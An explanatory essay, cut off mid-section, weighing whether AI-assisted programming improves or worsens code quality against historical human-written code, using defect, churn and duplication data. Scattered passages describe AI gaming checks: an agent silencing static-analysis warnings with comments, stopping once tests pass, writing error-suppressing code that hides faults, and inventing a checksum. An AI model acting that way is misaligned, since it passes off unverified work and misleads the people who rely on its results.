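# Does AI-assisted programming raise or lower average code quality compared with human developers of the past?

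## What code quality means and how AI-assisted programming works

AI-assisted programming means writing software with a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to produce more of the same kind. The model may only finish the line a programmer is typing, or it may work as a coding agent that takes a task, edits files, runs tests and proposes a finished change. Until about 2021, people typed nearly all the software in use, with some help from code generators and snippets copied from the web. At some large companies, AI now generates most new code. Google put the AI share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

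Programmers disagree about whether AI-assisted programming has made the average piece of code better or worse than what human developers used to write, partly because the question is ambiguous. "Average quality" could mean the quality of the average line, the average change or the average finished product, and some aspects of quality can improve while others get worse. "Human developers of the past" includes both the engineers who wrote flight-control software and the student who put a guest book on a web page in 1999. Any comparison therefore needs a human baseline, which is the human-written code, from the same projects or from an earlier period, that AI-written code is compared with. AI-written code means every line that came from a model, whether or not a person later edited or reviewed it.

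### Rival meanings of quality

Barbara Kitchenham and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's 1996 article *Software Quality: The Elusive Target* describes five views of quality, borrowed from the management scholar David Garvin. In the transcendental view, people can recognise quality but cannot define it. The user view defines quality as fitness for the user's purpose, the manufacturing view as conformity to a specification, the product view as measurable properties of the product itself, and the value-based view as what a customer will pay for. A payroll program that always pays the right salary, but whose code is too tangled to change safely, does well on the user view and badly on the product view. Much of the dispute over AI-written code seems similar, with managers and maintainers judging the same program by different views of quality.

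Software engineers usually divide code quality into external quality, which is how well code does its job when it runs, and internal quality, which is how easily people or programs can understand and change it. The usual checklist is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose current edition (ISO, 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics. Functional suitability is whether the functions meet the intended users' needs, including the need for accurate results. Performance efficiency concerns speed and the use of resources such as memory and energy. Compatibility is the ability to exchange information with other products and share an environment with them, and interaction capability is roughly what the 2011 edition called usability. The other five, as summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, are reliability (the product keeps working under stated conditions for a stated time),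 security (people and programs have only the level of data access they are authorised to have), maintainability, flexibility (the product adapts to other hardware and surroundings) and safety (it avoids harm to people, property and the environment).

Internal quality falls mainly under maintainability, though flexibility also covers some of it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how AI assistants affect later work on the same code, starts from the definition of maintainability in the 2011 edition of the ISO standard: how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve, correct or adapt it. That edition divided maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. ISO gives no formula for combining all nine quality characteristics into one score, so two careful people can agree on every measurement and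 still disagree about which of two programs is better.

A small function shows how external and internal quality come apart. A shop charges for parcels by country and weight, and adds 10 euros above 20 kilograms. One programmer repeats the rule for each country:

```python
def shipping(weight, country):
    if country == "FR":
        if weight > 20:
            return 4 + 1.5 * weight + 10
        return 4 + 1.5 * weight
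    if country == "DE":
        if weight > 20:
            return 5 + 1.2 * weight + 10
        return 5 + 1.2 * weight
    if country == "IT":
        if weight > 20:
            return 6 + 1.4 * weight + 10
        return 6 + 1.4 * weight
```

Another keeps the prices in a table:

```python
RATES = {"FR": (4, 1.5), "DE": (5, 1.2), "IT": (6, 1.4)}
HEAVY_LIMIT_KG = 20
HEAVY_SURCHARGE = 10

def shipping(weight, country):
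    base, per_kg = RATES[country]
    surcharge = HEAVY_SURCHARGE if weight > HEAVY_LIMIT_KG else 0
    return base + per_kg * weight + surcharge
```

Both versions give the same price for every parcel to the three countries, such as 17 euros for 10 kilograms to Germany and 51 euros for 30. If the shop raises the surcharge to 12 euros, a programmer edits one number in the table version but has to find and edit three in the repeated version. Missing the Italian one produces no error message, but heavy parcels to Italy are then priced 2 euros too low. But if Italy gets a rule that no other country has, such as a flat rate for its islands, the rule is easy to add to the repeated version, while the table version needs rework. How easy code is to change therefore depends on which change comes next, and the author has to guess that.

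Copying and pasting in the repeated version saved a few minutes but made every later price change more work. Programmers call this trade-off technical debt. They call the duplication itself a code smell, a pattern that tends to make code harder to change.

### From writing to release

A programmer or agent normally works on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the shared code. People inside companies often call this a "change". Automated tests, which are small programs, call the proposed code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, for example that shipping 30 kilograms to Germany costs 51 euros. Static analysis tools check the text of the code for suspicious patterns without running it. A colleague reads the differences between the old and new code, asks for corrections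 and approves the change. The change then merges into the main branch, and a release delivers the new version to users, minutes later at some companies and months later at others. When something breaks, the team can revert the change, which undoes it in the shared code, or roll back the release, which returns the previous version to service.

Each of these steps can catch a fault, so what reaches users depends on the checking as well as on the author. The checking has come under strain as changes have become more numerous and larger. At Spotify, the number of merged changes per month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reworked its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to handle them. *AI in engineering* (2026), which discusses customer data from DX, a firm that sells measurement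 tools to software departments, puts the average PR at 72 lines, up from 42. Brian Houck, a scientist at DX, worries that large PRs are harder to review and revert, and more likely to be approved without careful review.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026 and found that success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low. Review and integration still lagged behind the new work developers were starting.

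### The common measures and their weak points

Nobody can measure code quality directly, so researchers and companies count things that tend to go with it. All of these counts can mislead, and people who have to meet a target soon learn to improve the count without improving the code.

Defect density is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. Because it counts only known faults, it depends partly on how closely people look, and software with many users and thorough testers collects more fault reports than software nobody looks at. Code length also distorts it. Suppose the shop's tariff really sets the heavy limit at 25 kilograms, so that both versions of the shipping function contain the same fault. The repeated version has 13 lines and the table version has 7, so their defect densities are 77 and 143 faults per thousand lines, which makes the clumsier repeated version look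 nearly twice as good. Justin Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, thinks AI tends to write wordier code than people do. If he is right, defect density makes AI code look better than it is. A team can also improve its figure on purpose by padding its code or filing faults as feature requests.

Static-analysis warnings are easy to collect, even before anyone uses the software. They flag patterns such as an unused variable or untrusted text inserted directly into a database command, some of which may be harmless. Static analysis would not catch a wrong price in the shipping function, because it has no access to the shop's tariff. Counts of code smells also don't show whether code does what it is meant to do, but they bear more directly on internal quality. CodeHealth, a score from the company CodeScene, where Borg works, starts each file at 10 and lowers it towards 1 for each of more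 than 25 kinds of smell. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which lower scores went with higher maintenance costs and more defects. CodeScene scores a whole project by averaging its files, weighted by size, so adding a few thousand lines of smell-free filler would raise the average without improving any bad file. Warnings are easier to game, because a programmer, or an agent told to clear them, can add a comment that silences the rule.

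Churn is the share of new lines that people rewrite or delete soon after adding them. High churn can mean that the code was wrong, but it can also mean that a team was experimenting, which is healthy, or that people rewrite more because rewriting has become easier. Low churn doesn't show that code is good either, because people also leave code alone when they are afraid to change it. Developers can also lower the figure by keeping unfinished work private until it settles.

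The revert rate, the share of accepted changes that a team later undoes, comes from the project's own history and depends less on opinion. But many teams "fix forward", repairing a bad change with another change, and the faults they fix this way aren't counted as reverts. Houck's point about size also applies here. If large PRs are harder to revert, a team's revert rate could fall as its PRs get larger, even while its code gets worse.

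Change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure needing a fix. DX computes it from rollbacks and failed releases and compares it with an industry benchmark of 4%. Of these counts, it is the closest to what users experience, but a misplaced button and a day-long outage can each count as one failure. Because it is a rate, it can also stay at 4% while a team goes from 100 releases a month to 200 and its failures rise from four to eight. Splitting work into many trivial releases or defining failure narrowly lowers the rate.

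The last measure is the time someone needs to make a later change, which Borg and colleagues use as their main stand-in for maintainability. Researchers give the code to a new developer, ask for a new feature, and time the work. This is the most direct test of internal quality available, but it is expensive, and the result depends on the feature chosen, as the Italian islands example showed. Developers also vary in skill, so a reliable result requires many of them. Outside an experiment, a team can make later changes look quick by doing them badly.

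Agents complicate this last measure. DX asks developers how comfortable they feel modifying the code they are working on and whether they trust their changes not to break anything in production. The two scores used to rise and fall together, but in 2026 comfort was rising while trust was falling. Houck suspects that the meaning of "maintainable" has shifted, and imagines a developer reasoning that "it's maintainable because I'm not expected to do anything". If an agent will make the next change, the time a person would have needed may matter less, although someone is still responsible for the result.

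In the notes to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic says that teams game every technical metric they have. That may be true, but the effect of gaming depends on the metric. Houck likes to track the number of PRs a whole team merges because teams game it by splitting their work into smaller PRs, which reviewers want anyway. Gaming defect density instead leads teams to pad the code with extra lines.

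### Completion, chat and agents

Borg and colleagues, following Gene Kim and Steve Yegge, sort AI programming tools into three generations. The first, completion tools, arrived with GitHub Copilot in 2021. The model receives mostly the code around the cursor and suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. After the French and German blocks of the repeated shipping function, a completion tool would very likely suggest an Italian block with the same structure.

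Chat tools spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A programmer describes what the code should do, gets back a whole function or file, and pastes it in. Editors such as Cursor and Windsurf later built the chat into the editor, so programmers didn't have to paste code and the model had more of the project to work from.

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, plan, act, check and revise in a loop until they meet a stopping condition. An agent asked to raise the parcel surcharge searches the project for the number, edits what it finds, runs the tests, reads any failures and tries again, then opens a pull request. The result depends heavily on the stopping condition. If the agent stops once the tests pass, and no test covers heavy parcels to Italy, it can leave the same fault that a hurried person would have left.

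Coding agents have become common very quickly. In 2023, 44% of developers reported using AI tools of any sort, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), which reviews the programming question-and-answer site's yearly surveys. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Use of Claude Code had risen to 39% from 18% in January, while use of Copilot had fallen to 21% from 29% a year earlier. JetBrains sells coding tools, including agents, but it set quotas by region and reweighted the answers, partly to correct for people who already knew its products.

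Other surveys give lower figures. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily use of agents at work at 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. Its respondents included students and academic researchers, but even among developers the figure was only 40%. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample either; Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see its yearly survey. The safest reading is that most professionals now use agents, and that between two fifths and two thirds used them daily by mid-2026, with that share probably still rising.

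Using AI to program doesn't necessarily mean having it write the code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that developers estimated on average that agents fully generated about 47% of their previous month's code, that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help, and that they wrote 27% with none. (The shares exceed 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer bands.) Developers varied widely. About 31% fell into a group whose code was 84% agent-generated, and 23% into a group that still wrote three quarters by hand. C and C++ programmers did the most manual work. DX counted merged code at its customers and found that AI wrote about half.

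Developers use AI more for writing software than for running it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it for debugging, compared with 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. Surveys provide much less information about quality. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025 and found quality assurance among the tasks in only four. Comparing AI users with non-users is no longer much help either. DX dropped that comparison for its 2026 report because 95% of the developers in its data were using AI and Reock could not find a control group.

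## How good human-written code was before AI assistants

DX can no longer find developers who work without AI, so a human baseline now has to come from past records, which are patchy. Some companies and open-source projects recorded faults reported after release, and since about 2000 researchers and tool vendors have run fault-finding programs on large amounts of code. Both sources give defect densities, but these differ by factors of ten or even a hundred, largely because people counted different things.

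### Faults that people reported

*An Overview of Software Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) gathered figures for 109 projects from 19 published papers. The figures count faults found after release, over whatever period the original paper covered. The median project had 4.3 faults per thousand lines, and the mean was 7.47. Individual projects ranged from about 0.05 to nearly 50. A few very bad projects pull the mean up, so most projects had fewer faults per thousand lines than the mean.

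Cusumano, MacCormack and colleagues (2003), in *A Global Survey of Software Development Practices*, asked teams from 104 finished projects at firms such as Hitachi, IBM, Microsoft and Infosys how many defects customers had reported in the first 12 months after delivery. The median in the final results was 0.15 per thousand lines of code, nearly thirty times lower than in the collection by Shah and colleagues. The definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a year of customer reports misses faults that surface later or that only developers notice. Selection may explain some more, because the questionnaire required detailed records and Cusumano and colleagues suspected that well-managed projects were more likely to complete it. About four in five of the responding projects had reviewed their code.

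The survey team also got the US median wrong in its June 2003 draft, reporting 0.03 because it had treated blank answers as zeros. After the team filled in the missing answers or dropped the projects that had them, the US median rose to 0.40, as eWeek reported in a column correcting its earlier account of the draft.

If an AI-assisted team's code had 2 faults per thousand lines, its fault rate would be half the median in the collection by Shah and colleagues but thirteen times the median in the survey.

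The consultant Capers Jones has published some of the industry's best-known averages. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives "approximate U.S. averages" from more than 13,000 projects: 5.00 defects per function point, of which teams removed 85% before delivery, leaving 0.75. A function point is a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users, such as taking inputs and producing reports, rather than on its length. The defects include mistakes in requirements, designs and user manuals as well as in code. Coding accounted for only 0.09 of the 0.75 delivered defects and faulty repairs for another 0.12, so most of the total had little to do with how people wrote code.

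The source of these numbers is unclear. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* found identical tables of US averages in talks that Capers Jones gave between 2000 and 2013, most of them billed as surveys of that year's state of the art. According to DevelopSense, Jones listed about 600 companies and 12,000 projects as sources in 2002, but had written in an earlier book that data of this kind is "clearly biased" because very few companies track defects precisely enough. In The Shape of Code's *Applied Software Measurement*, Derek Jones (no relation) describes the numbers in one of Capers Jones's books as mostly made up or estimated from other numbers. Averages that stayed the same for 13 years can't show a trend, and they are a poor baseline for any comparison finer than an order of magnitude.

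### Faults that tools found

Static analysis checks every line of code in the same way, whereas fault reports depend on where users and testers happen to look. From 2006 Coverity, which Synopsys later bought, scanned open-source projects for free and published the results beside those of its paying customers. A "defect" in these reports is anything Coverity's tool flagged. An early edition, *Scan Report on Open Source Software*, left comments and blank lines out of the line count.

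| Report | Open source, per 1,000 lines | Proprietary, per 1,000 lines | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.45 | 0.64 | New analysis engine that finds more defects |
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 | More checks than in 2008 |
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.72 | Mostly C and C++ |
| 2013, as restated a year later | 0.66 | 0.77 | C, C++, Java and C# |
| 2014 | 0.61 | 0.76 | C, C++, Java and C# |

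The 2011 row comes from Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*, and the 2012 row comes from SecurityWeek. The first 2013 row comes from Channel Futures' *Coverity Scan Open Source Code Is Better Quality*, and the last two rows come from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015).

Open-source defect density rose 50% in the year to 2012 because Coverity kept adding checks to its tool, which then found more defects in the same sort of code. The Ganssle Group's *Coverity Scan 2012* notes that density also doubled between 2008 and 2012 for this reason. Fixing defects lowered the density. Developers fixed nearly 152,000 of the reported defects in 2014 alone, more than in all the years from 2006 to 2013, so a project's score depended on how diligently its team fixed what Coverity found as well as on how carefully it had written the code. Synopsys'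 *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) calls a density of 1.0 the accepted industry standard for good quality. Every average in the table meets that standard, so it doesn't separate good code from ordinary code very well.

Researchers have studied the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, more thoroughly than almost any other program. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) ran twelve checkers over 21 releases from 1994 to 2001 and found about 1,000 distinct faults. Each checker looks for violations of one rule, such as "do not use freed memory". A decade later, *Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) repeated the work on newer releases, and *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) extended it. Chou and colleagues had never released their checkers, so Palix and colleagues rebuilt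 ten of them from the published descriptions.

The counts for Linux 2.4.1, the one release both teams studied, are a warning that careful researchers can get very different results from the same public code. Chou and colleagues confirmed 69 places where the code made inconsistent assumptions about whether a pointer was empty. Palix and colleagues, working from the description of the same rule, found 257. For missing checks on the size of data supplied by users, Chou's team found 54 and Palix's team found 11.

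Palix and colleagues also checked the hits by hand. They judged 3,146 of the 5,169 distinct reports for the releases from 2003 to 2011 to be real faults, so about two in five were false alarms. By this measure Linux 3.0, released in July 2011, had fewer than 0.09 faults per thousand lines. That is far below Coverity's averages, but ten rules will naturally catch fewer faults than a commercial tool with many more rules.

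Fault density also does not translate directly into failures. In 1999, Norman Fenton and Martin Neil warned against equating the two, as Capers Jones had proposed, because the idea had not held up when tested against data (quoted in yegor256, *Defects Density*). The harm a fault causes can range from none, if nobody runs the code, to stopping a whole company's work, if the fault is in a login screen.

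### How far apart human teams were

In the corrected 2003 survey, the median number of customer-reported defects per thousand lines of code was 0.02 for 27 Japanese projects and 0.40 for 31 American ones. Cusumano thought Japanese firms had carried over their quality-control experience from other products. In *The Puzzle of Japanese Software*, published in Communications of the ACM, he also wondered whether so few bugs pointed to an overly rigid style of development. Cusumano and colleagues warned that the regions also differed in their kinds of software, customers and reliability requirements.

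Some of the gap between countries may come from how people count lines. In a Usenet discussion of Japanese defect rates, Harrison (1990), a computer scientist at Portland State University, guessed that some firms were counting their code as the equivalent number of lines in assembly language, which needs many more lines to do the same job. A Fortran program with 15 bugs in 5,000 lines has 3 bugs per thousand lines, but if the conversion multiplied the line count by ten, the rate would fall to 0.3.

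Differences in how errors are counted don't explain the gap between ordinary software and the most careful work. Charles Fishman's 1996 *Fast Company* article, *They Write the Right Stuff*, describes the group that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. The last three versions at the time, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, or about 0.002 per thousand lines. The worst projects in the collection by Shah and colleagues had more than ten thousand times that density. The shuttle group had detailed specifications, a large budget and a single customer, and most business software projects had none of these advantages.

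Quality also varied within single programs. Chou and colleagues found that drivers, the parts of Linux that operate particular devices, had error rates three to seven times higher than the rest of the kernel for some kinds of fault. For the most heavily clustered kind, all the errors were in fewer than a tenth of the files they checked. They attributed this clustering mainly to programmers who didn't know a rule of the kernel and so broke it repeatedly.

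Whether open-source or commercial code looks better can depend on which defects one counts. In the 2014 Coverity report, open-source code had a lower overall defect density. In Java programs, however, it had 8.61 defects from a standard list of web security problems per 100,000 lines, compared with 0.56 for commercial code. Synopsys suggested that commercial teams were working to meet security standards while open-source teams put features first.

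A single historical average combines all of this, so whether AI-written code beats "human code" depends mostly on the mix of projects in the average. A company that wants to know whether AI has improved its own payroll system learns little from an average of Hitachi, volunteer driver authors and start-ups.

### Faults that people copied

Programmers often copied existing mistakes, as language models are commonly criticized for doing. Chou and colleagues traced 34 errors in one Linux driver file to cut-and-paste, with one mistake copied 10 times and another 24 times. They thought programmers tended to assume that working code was correct, but faulty code often works until a rare condition triggers the fault.

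The web made copying code much easier. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Felix Fischer and colleagues collected code snippets from the question-and-answer site that handle security tasks in Android apps, such as encrypting data or checking that a connection is genuine. They labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, trained a classifier on those to label the rest, and searched for matching code in 1.3 million apps from Google's app store. Of these apps, 15.4% contained a security-related snippet from the site, and 97.9% of those, nearly 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet.

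Attackers could not necessarily break into all of these apps, since an app may contain an insecure function and use it only for something harmless. A match also doesn't prove who copied from whom. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that human programmers thought through each line they wrote. Without a model, programmers of small mobile apps often took their security code from the first answer on a web page.

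### A rehearsal with programming languages

Years before anyone compared AI-written code with human code, researchers compared the quality of code written in different programming languages. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Baishakhi Ray and colleagues (2014) studied 729 popular projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits (saved changes to a project's code). They marked a commit as a bug fix if its message contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They estimated how the number of bug fixes varied with language, allowing for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of commits. Eleven languages had a statistically significant association with more or fewer defects than average, though they described the effects as small.

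Emery Berger and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the same data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* and could reproduce only part of the result. Some of the files counted as TypeScript were translations of menu text that also ended in ".ts". Some commits appeared more than once because projects had copied each other's histories. When independent programmers read a sample of the commits marked as bug fixes, they disagreed with the label in about a third of cases. Only 4 of the 11 associations remained after corrections for these problems and for the number of statistical tests, and Berger and colleagues called their practical size exceedingly small. Ray and colleagues replied that this largely confirmed their own conclusion, since they had urged caution about small effects from the start.

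Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters here because code is usually easier to sort by language than by whether AI wrote it. Anyone can open a file and see its language, yet researchers still misclassified some files. There is usually no trace of whether a model wrote a given line unless the team logged authorship as the code was written. Studies of AI code that find bug fixes by searching commit messages have the same problem with mislabelled commits. The projects also differ in ways that nobody measured. Shah and colleagues found a higher defect density in C projects than in Java projects, but people choose C for operating systems and device code, which are hard to get right in any language.

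### Why old code looks better than it was

Measuring old code that is still in use tends to overstate how good code was when it was written, because teams throw away programs that never worked well and repair the ones they keep. Suppose a company wrote ten programs of equal size in 2005. At release, five had 2 faults per thousand lines and five had 8, so the average was 5. By 2020 the company has scrapped the worse five and fixed half the faults in the others. Its surviving 2005 code now has 1 fault per thousand lines, a fifth of the average at release. A new program with 3 faults per thousand lines looks bad beside the surviving code, though it would have been better than average in 2005.

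Repair on this scale happened in Linux. When Btrfs, a system for storing files, entered the kernel in 2009, it had 36 faults of the kinds that Palix and colleagues checked for. By July 2011 it had 6. Comparing a model's output from last week with the Btrfs code of 2011 would be like comparing a first draft with a corrected text. A fair test would compare code of the same age and with the same amount of use.

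Chou and colleagues found that in Linux 2.4.1, the newest quarter of files had up to twice the error rate of the oldest. They took this as evidence that code "hardens" with time. Palix and colleagues split the files of the same release into six age groups instead of four. Files between 8 and 26 months old had the highest error rate and the newest files had the lowest, so age is only a rough guide to error rate.

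Only 20% of the lines in the December 2003 Linux release were still unaltered in July 2011, and almost all of those supported old hardware, old platforms or network protocols that no longer change. People had left this code alone because few of them needed it any more, so its survival is not evidence of quality.

Records from the time also left out faults that nobody had found yet. Chou and colleagues estimated that a fault stayed in Linux for 1.8 years on average before someone fixed it, and Palix and colleagues estimated 2.5 to 3 years for later releases. AI tools are now finding vulnerabilities that had been in human-written code for much longer. Fault counts from the period, even those from the day of release, were therefore too low by an unknown amount and make past code look better than it was.

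### Whether quality was rising or falling before 2021

The density of faults in Linux rose and then fell. Between version 1.0 in 1994 and version 2.4.1 in 2001, the code grew about 17-fold and the number of faults that Chou and colleagues tracked grew about 33-fold, so density roughly doubled. From the end of 2003 to July 2011, the code grew by 160% but the number of faults that Palix and colleagues counted grew by only 12.5%, so density fell by 57%. Developers were introducing faults at a growing rate during this second period, but the rate at which they removed faults was growing slightly faster.

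The other series are much weaker. Synopsys reported an improvement from 2013 to 2014 in both open-source code (0.66 to 0.61) and commercial code (0.77 to 0.76), but both changes are smaller than the margin of 0.09 either way that it gave for its averages. The customer surveys show larger improvements, but their data are weak. Between a 1990 study that Cusumano wrote with Chris Kemerer and a 2003 survey, the median fell from 0.8 to 0.40 for American projects and from 0.2 to 0.02 for Japanese ones. The 1990 medians came from only 31 projects, the later survey was not a random sample, and its first draft was wrong by more than a factor of ten for the United States.

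We can be fairly confident that heavily used, actively maintained open-source programs such as Linux had fewer simple faults per line in 2011 than in 2003. Nobody seems to have tracked comparable in-house projects at ordinary companies with a consistent measure for long enough to show a trend. The data series described here end in 2014, seven years before GitHub Copilot, and include almost nothing on how easy the code was to change. People who argue that AI reversed a long improvement in code quality, or halted a decline, are assuming a trend that nobody measured.

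## The view that AI lowers average quality

People who hold this view mostly accept that language models can write correct code, but they argue that a codebase, meaning all the code behind a product, gets worse when writing code becomes much faster and the rest of the work doesn't. A developer with an agent can produce a week's worth of code in an afternoon, but a colleague still needs about as long as before to read it, so teams accept more code with less scrutiny. The model has seen only part of the codebase, so it writes functions that the project already has. Adding code is now so much easier than tidying it that people stop tidying, and they end up responsible for code they never thought through. The next developer or model then assumes this is how the project's code should be written and copies it.

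Bill Harding, chief executive of GitClear, which sells tools for measuring changes to code, has supplied most of the numbers. Software Improvement Group and Faros, which also sell software measurement, argue parts of the case, as does the engineer Rob Bowley. The three companies might gain customers when managers worry about code quality.

### Cheap writing and scarce review

Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. One developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, two weeks into the review, still had not reviewed every file. Another admitted to pushing AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. Of the respondents, 47.4% said they had seen review quality drop. Although 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code,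 only 46.0% named automated tests as one of their methods.

Vendor reports describe the same pressure across many firms. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) attributes rising technical debt to review capacity that has not kept pace with AI. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) makes the stronger claim that organisations with good engineering practices before AI saw the same fall in quality as those without.

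*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) provides some direct evidence on scrutiny. It used logs from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025 by how heavily the developer had used AI. Colleagues spent 3.1 times as long reviewing the work of each regular AI user as that of each non-user (416 versus 133 minutes a week). But regular users produced 4.2 times as much, so each unit of output got about three quarters of the review time. Harding suggests that experienced developers polish AI code before anyone else sees it. The pessimists' account fits the figures just as well, and Harding left for later research whether the lighter review led to more defects.

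LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at one large technology company, where reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads on AI-generated changes. So the claim that review is the bottleneck looks sound, but reviewers probably approve AI code with little scrutiny at some firms and not others.

### GitClear's figures on duplication, churn and refactoring

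In the same LeadDev article, Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, says models duplicate code because they often lack context about the existing codebase and its architecture. Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, points out that people also rewrite utilities they have never come across, though people can ask each other.

GitClear tries to measure the result by sorting changed lines into kinds. When a programmer moves a block of code so that several parts of the program can share it, GitClear records the lines as moved and treats them as a sign of refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. It measures churn over two weeks.

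The company's newest report, done with the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

| What GitClear measured | Change over the period |
|---|---|
| Repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines | up 81% |
| Moved lines | down 70% |
| Changes to code untouched for more than a year | down 74% |
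| Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% |
| Code that suppresses errors | up 47% |

Suppressed errors are the least familiar of these problems. If the shipping function returned 0 for any country missing from its price table, it would never crash, but shipping to Spain would be free. Harding thinks models tend to write such code because nobody will label it a defect, and maintainers must later work out which error handling has a purpose.

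Earlier reports pointed the same way. Harding (2024) found that churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023 across 153 million changed lines. GitClear projected 7.1% for 2024, according to Ganglani's *AI Code Churn* (2026), but DesignRush's *AI-Assisted Development Is Creating a New Kind of Technical Debt* gives the actual figure as 5.7%, barely above 2023.

The 2025 report, on 211 million lines, found larger changes. According to GitClear's summary, moved lines had fallen from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10%. Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, adds that copied lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time in 2024. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026), an article on an MIT site, cites an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks. InfoWorld's summary, which GitClear reproduces on its press page, dates that whole increase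 to 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a rise of only 81% between 2023 and 2026, so GitClear probably changed how it counts or which projects it includes.

The biggest weakness of these reports is that they show a trend over time with no control group. LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) shows that Harding compared yearly AI adoption, taken from the Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, with the yearly code figures. Any other change in the industry, such as layoffs, would also affect those figures. The newest series also starts in 2023, when many developers already used AI tools, so it has no true pre-AI baseline.

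Only a quarter of the commits in the newest report were AI-assisted. If those commits had contained no moved lines, everyone else had carried on as in 2023, and all commits had been the same size, moved lines would have fallen by 25%, not 70%. The larger drop may have occurred because AI-assisted commits are much larger than the rest, or because GitClear missed a lot of AI use. But developers may also have started moving less code for reasons unrelated to AI.

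Harding's study of developer-weeks partly addressed this objection by measuring AI use directly. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week and non-users 9, a 9.4-fold difference by Harding's calculation. Regular users also copied 4.1 times as many lines and produced 4.2 times as much output. Relative to output, they therefore churned more than twice as much code as non-users but copied about the same amount.

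But the 9.4-fold figure for churn comes from comparing different people, and Harding says heavy AI users are more likely to be senior, to work at start-ups and to be having a productive week. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, their 4.2-fold advantage in output shrank to a 25% gain. The churn figure might shrink as much in a similar comparison. Harding also concedes that churn, which has many causes, is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code".

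Harding rejects the suspicion that GitClear profits from alarm, saying that its main incentive is to keep people measuring and that it reports AI's benefits as vigorously as its harms. His report that regular AI users produce four times as much test code as non-users partly supports this. Still, a firm that sells measurement gains from any striking result, whether or not it favors AI.

His January report also said that heavy AI users refactor *more*, because AI makes big changes take less effort, yet six months later GitClear reported a collapse in refactoring. Both could be true if agents mostly refactor by rewriting code in place, which wouldn't register as moved lines. The fall in changes to year-old code looks like better evidence of neglect, unless GitClear measures it as a share of all changes. If a team kept changing 100 old lines a week but added 1,600 new lines instead of 400, the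 old lines' share would drop by 71% without any neglect.

Duplication and refactoring are the easiest parts of the chain to check, because they leave traces in a project's history. The best check would compare similar projects with and without AI over time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon did something close to this with the Cursor editor and found more static-analysis warnings in the projects that adopted it.

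### The faults that developers report

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) sorted users' complaints about AI coding tools into 87 kinds of fault. They searched public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages in which developers blamed an AI tool, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They checked the 914 matches by hand and kept 230. Most of the rest were false matches, such as fixes for bugs that Copilot had found. They also read 299 conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised for something, and interviewed 20 developers and researchers.

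Mistakes in what the code did made up 38.8% of the instances. About a quarter were errors such as broken syntax or calls to functions that don't exist. In one commit, Copilot correctly updated a security library to a new version but invented the checksum a script uses to verify the download, so the script would have rejected the correct file.

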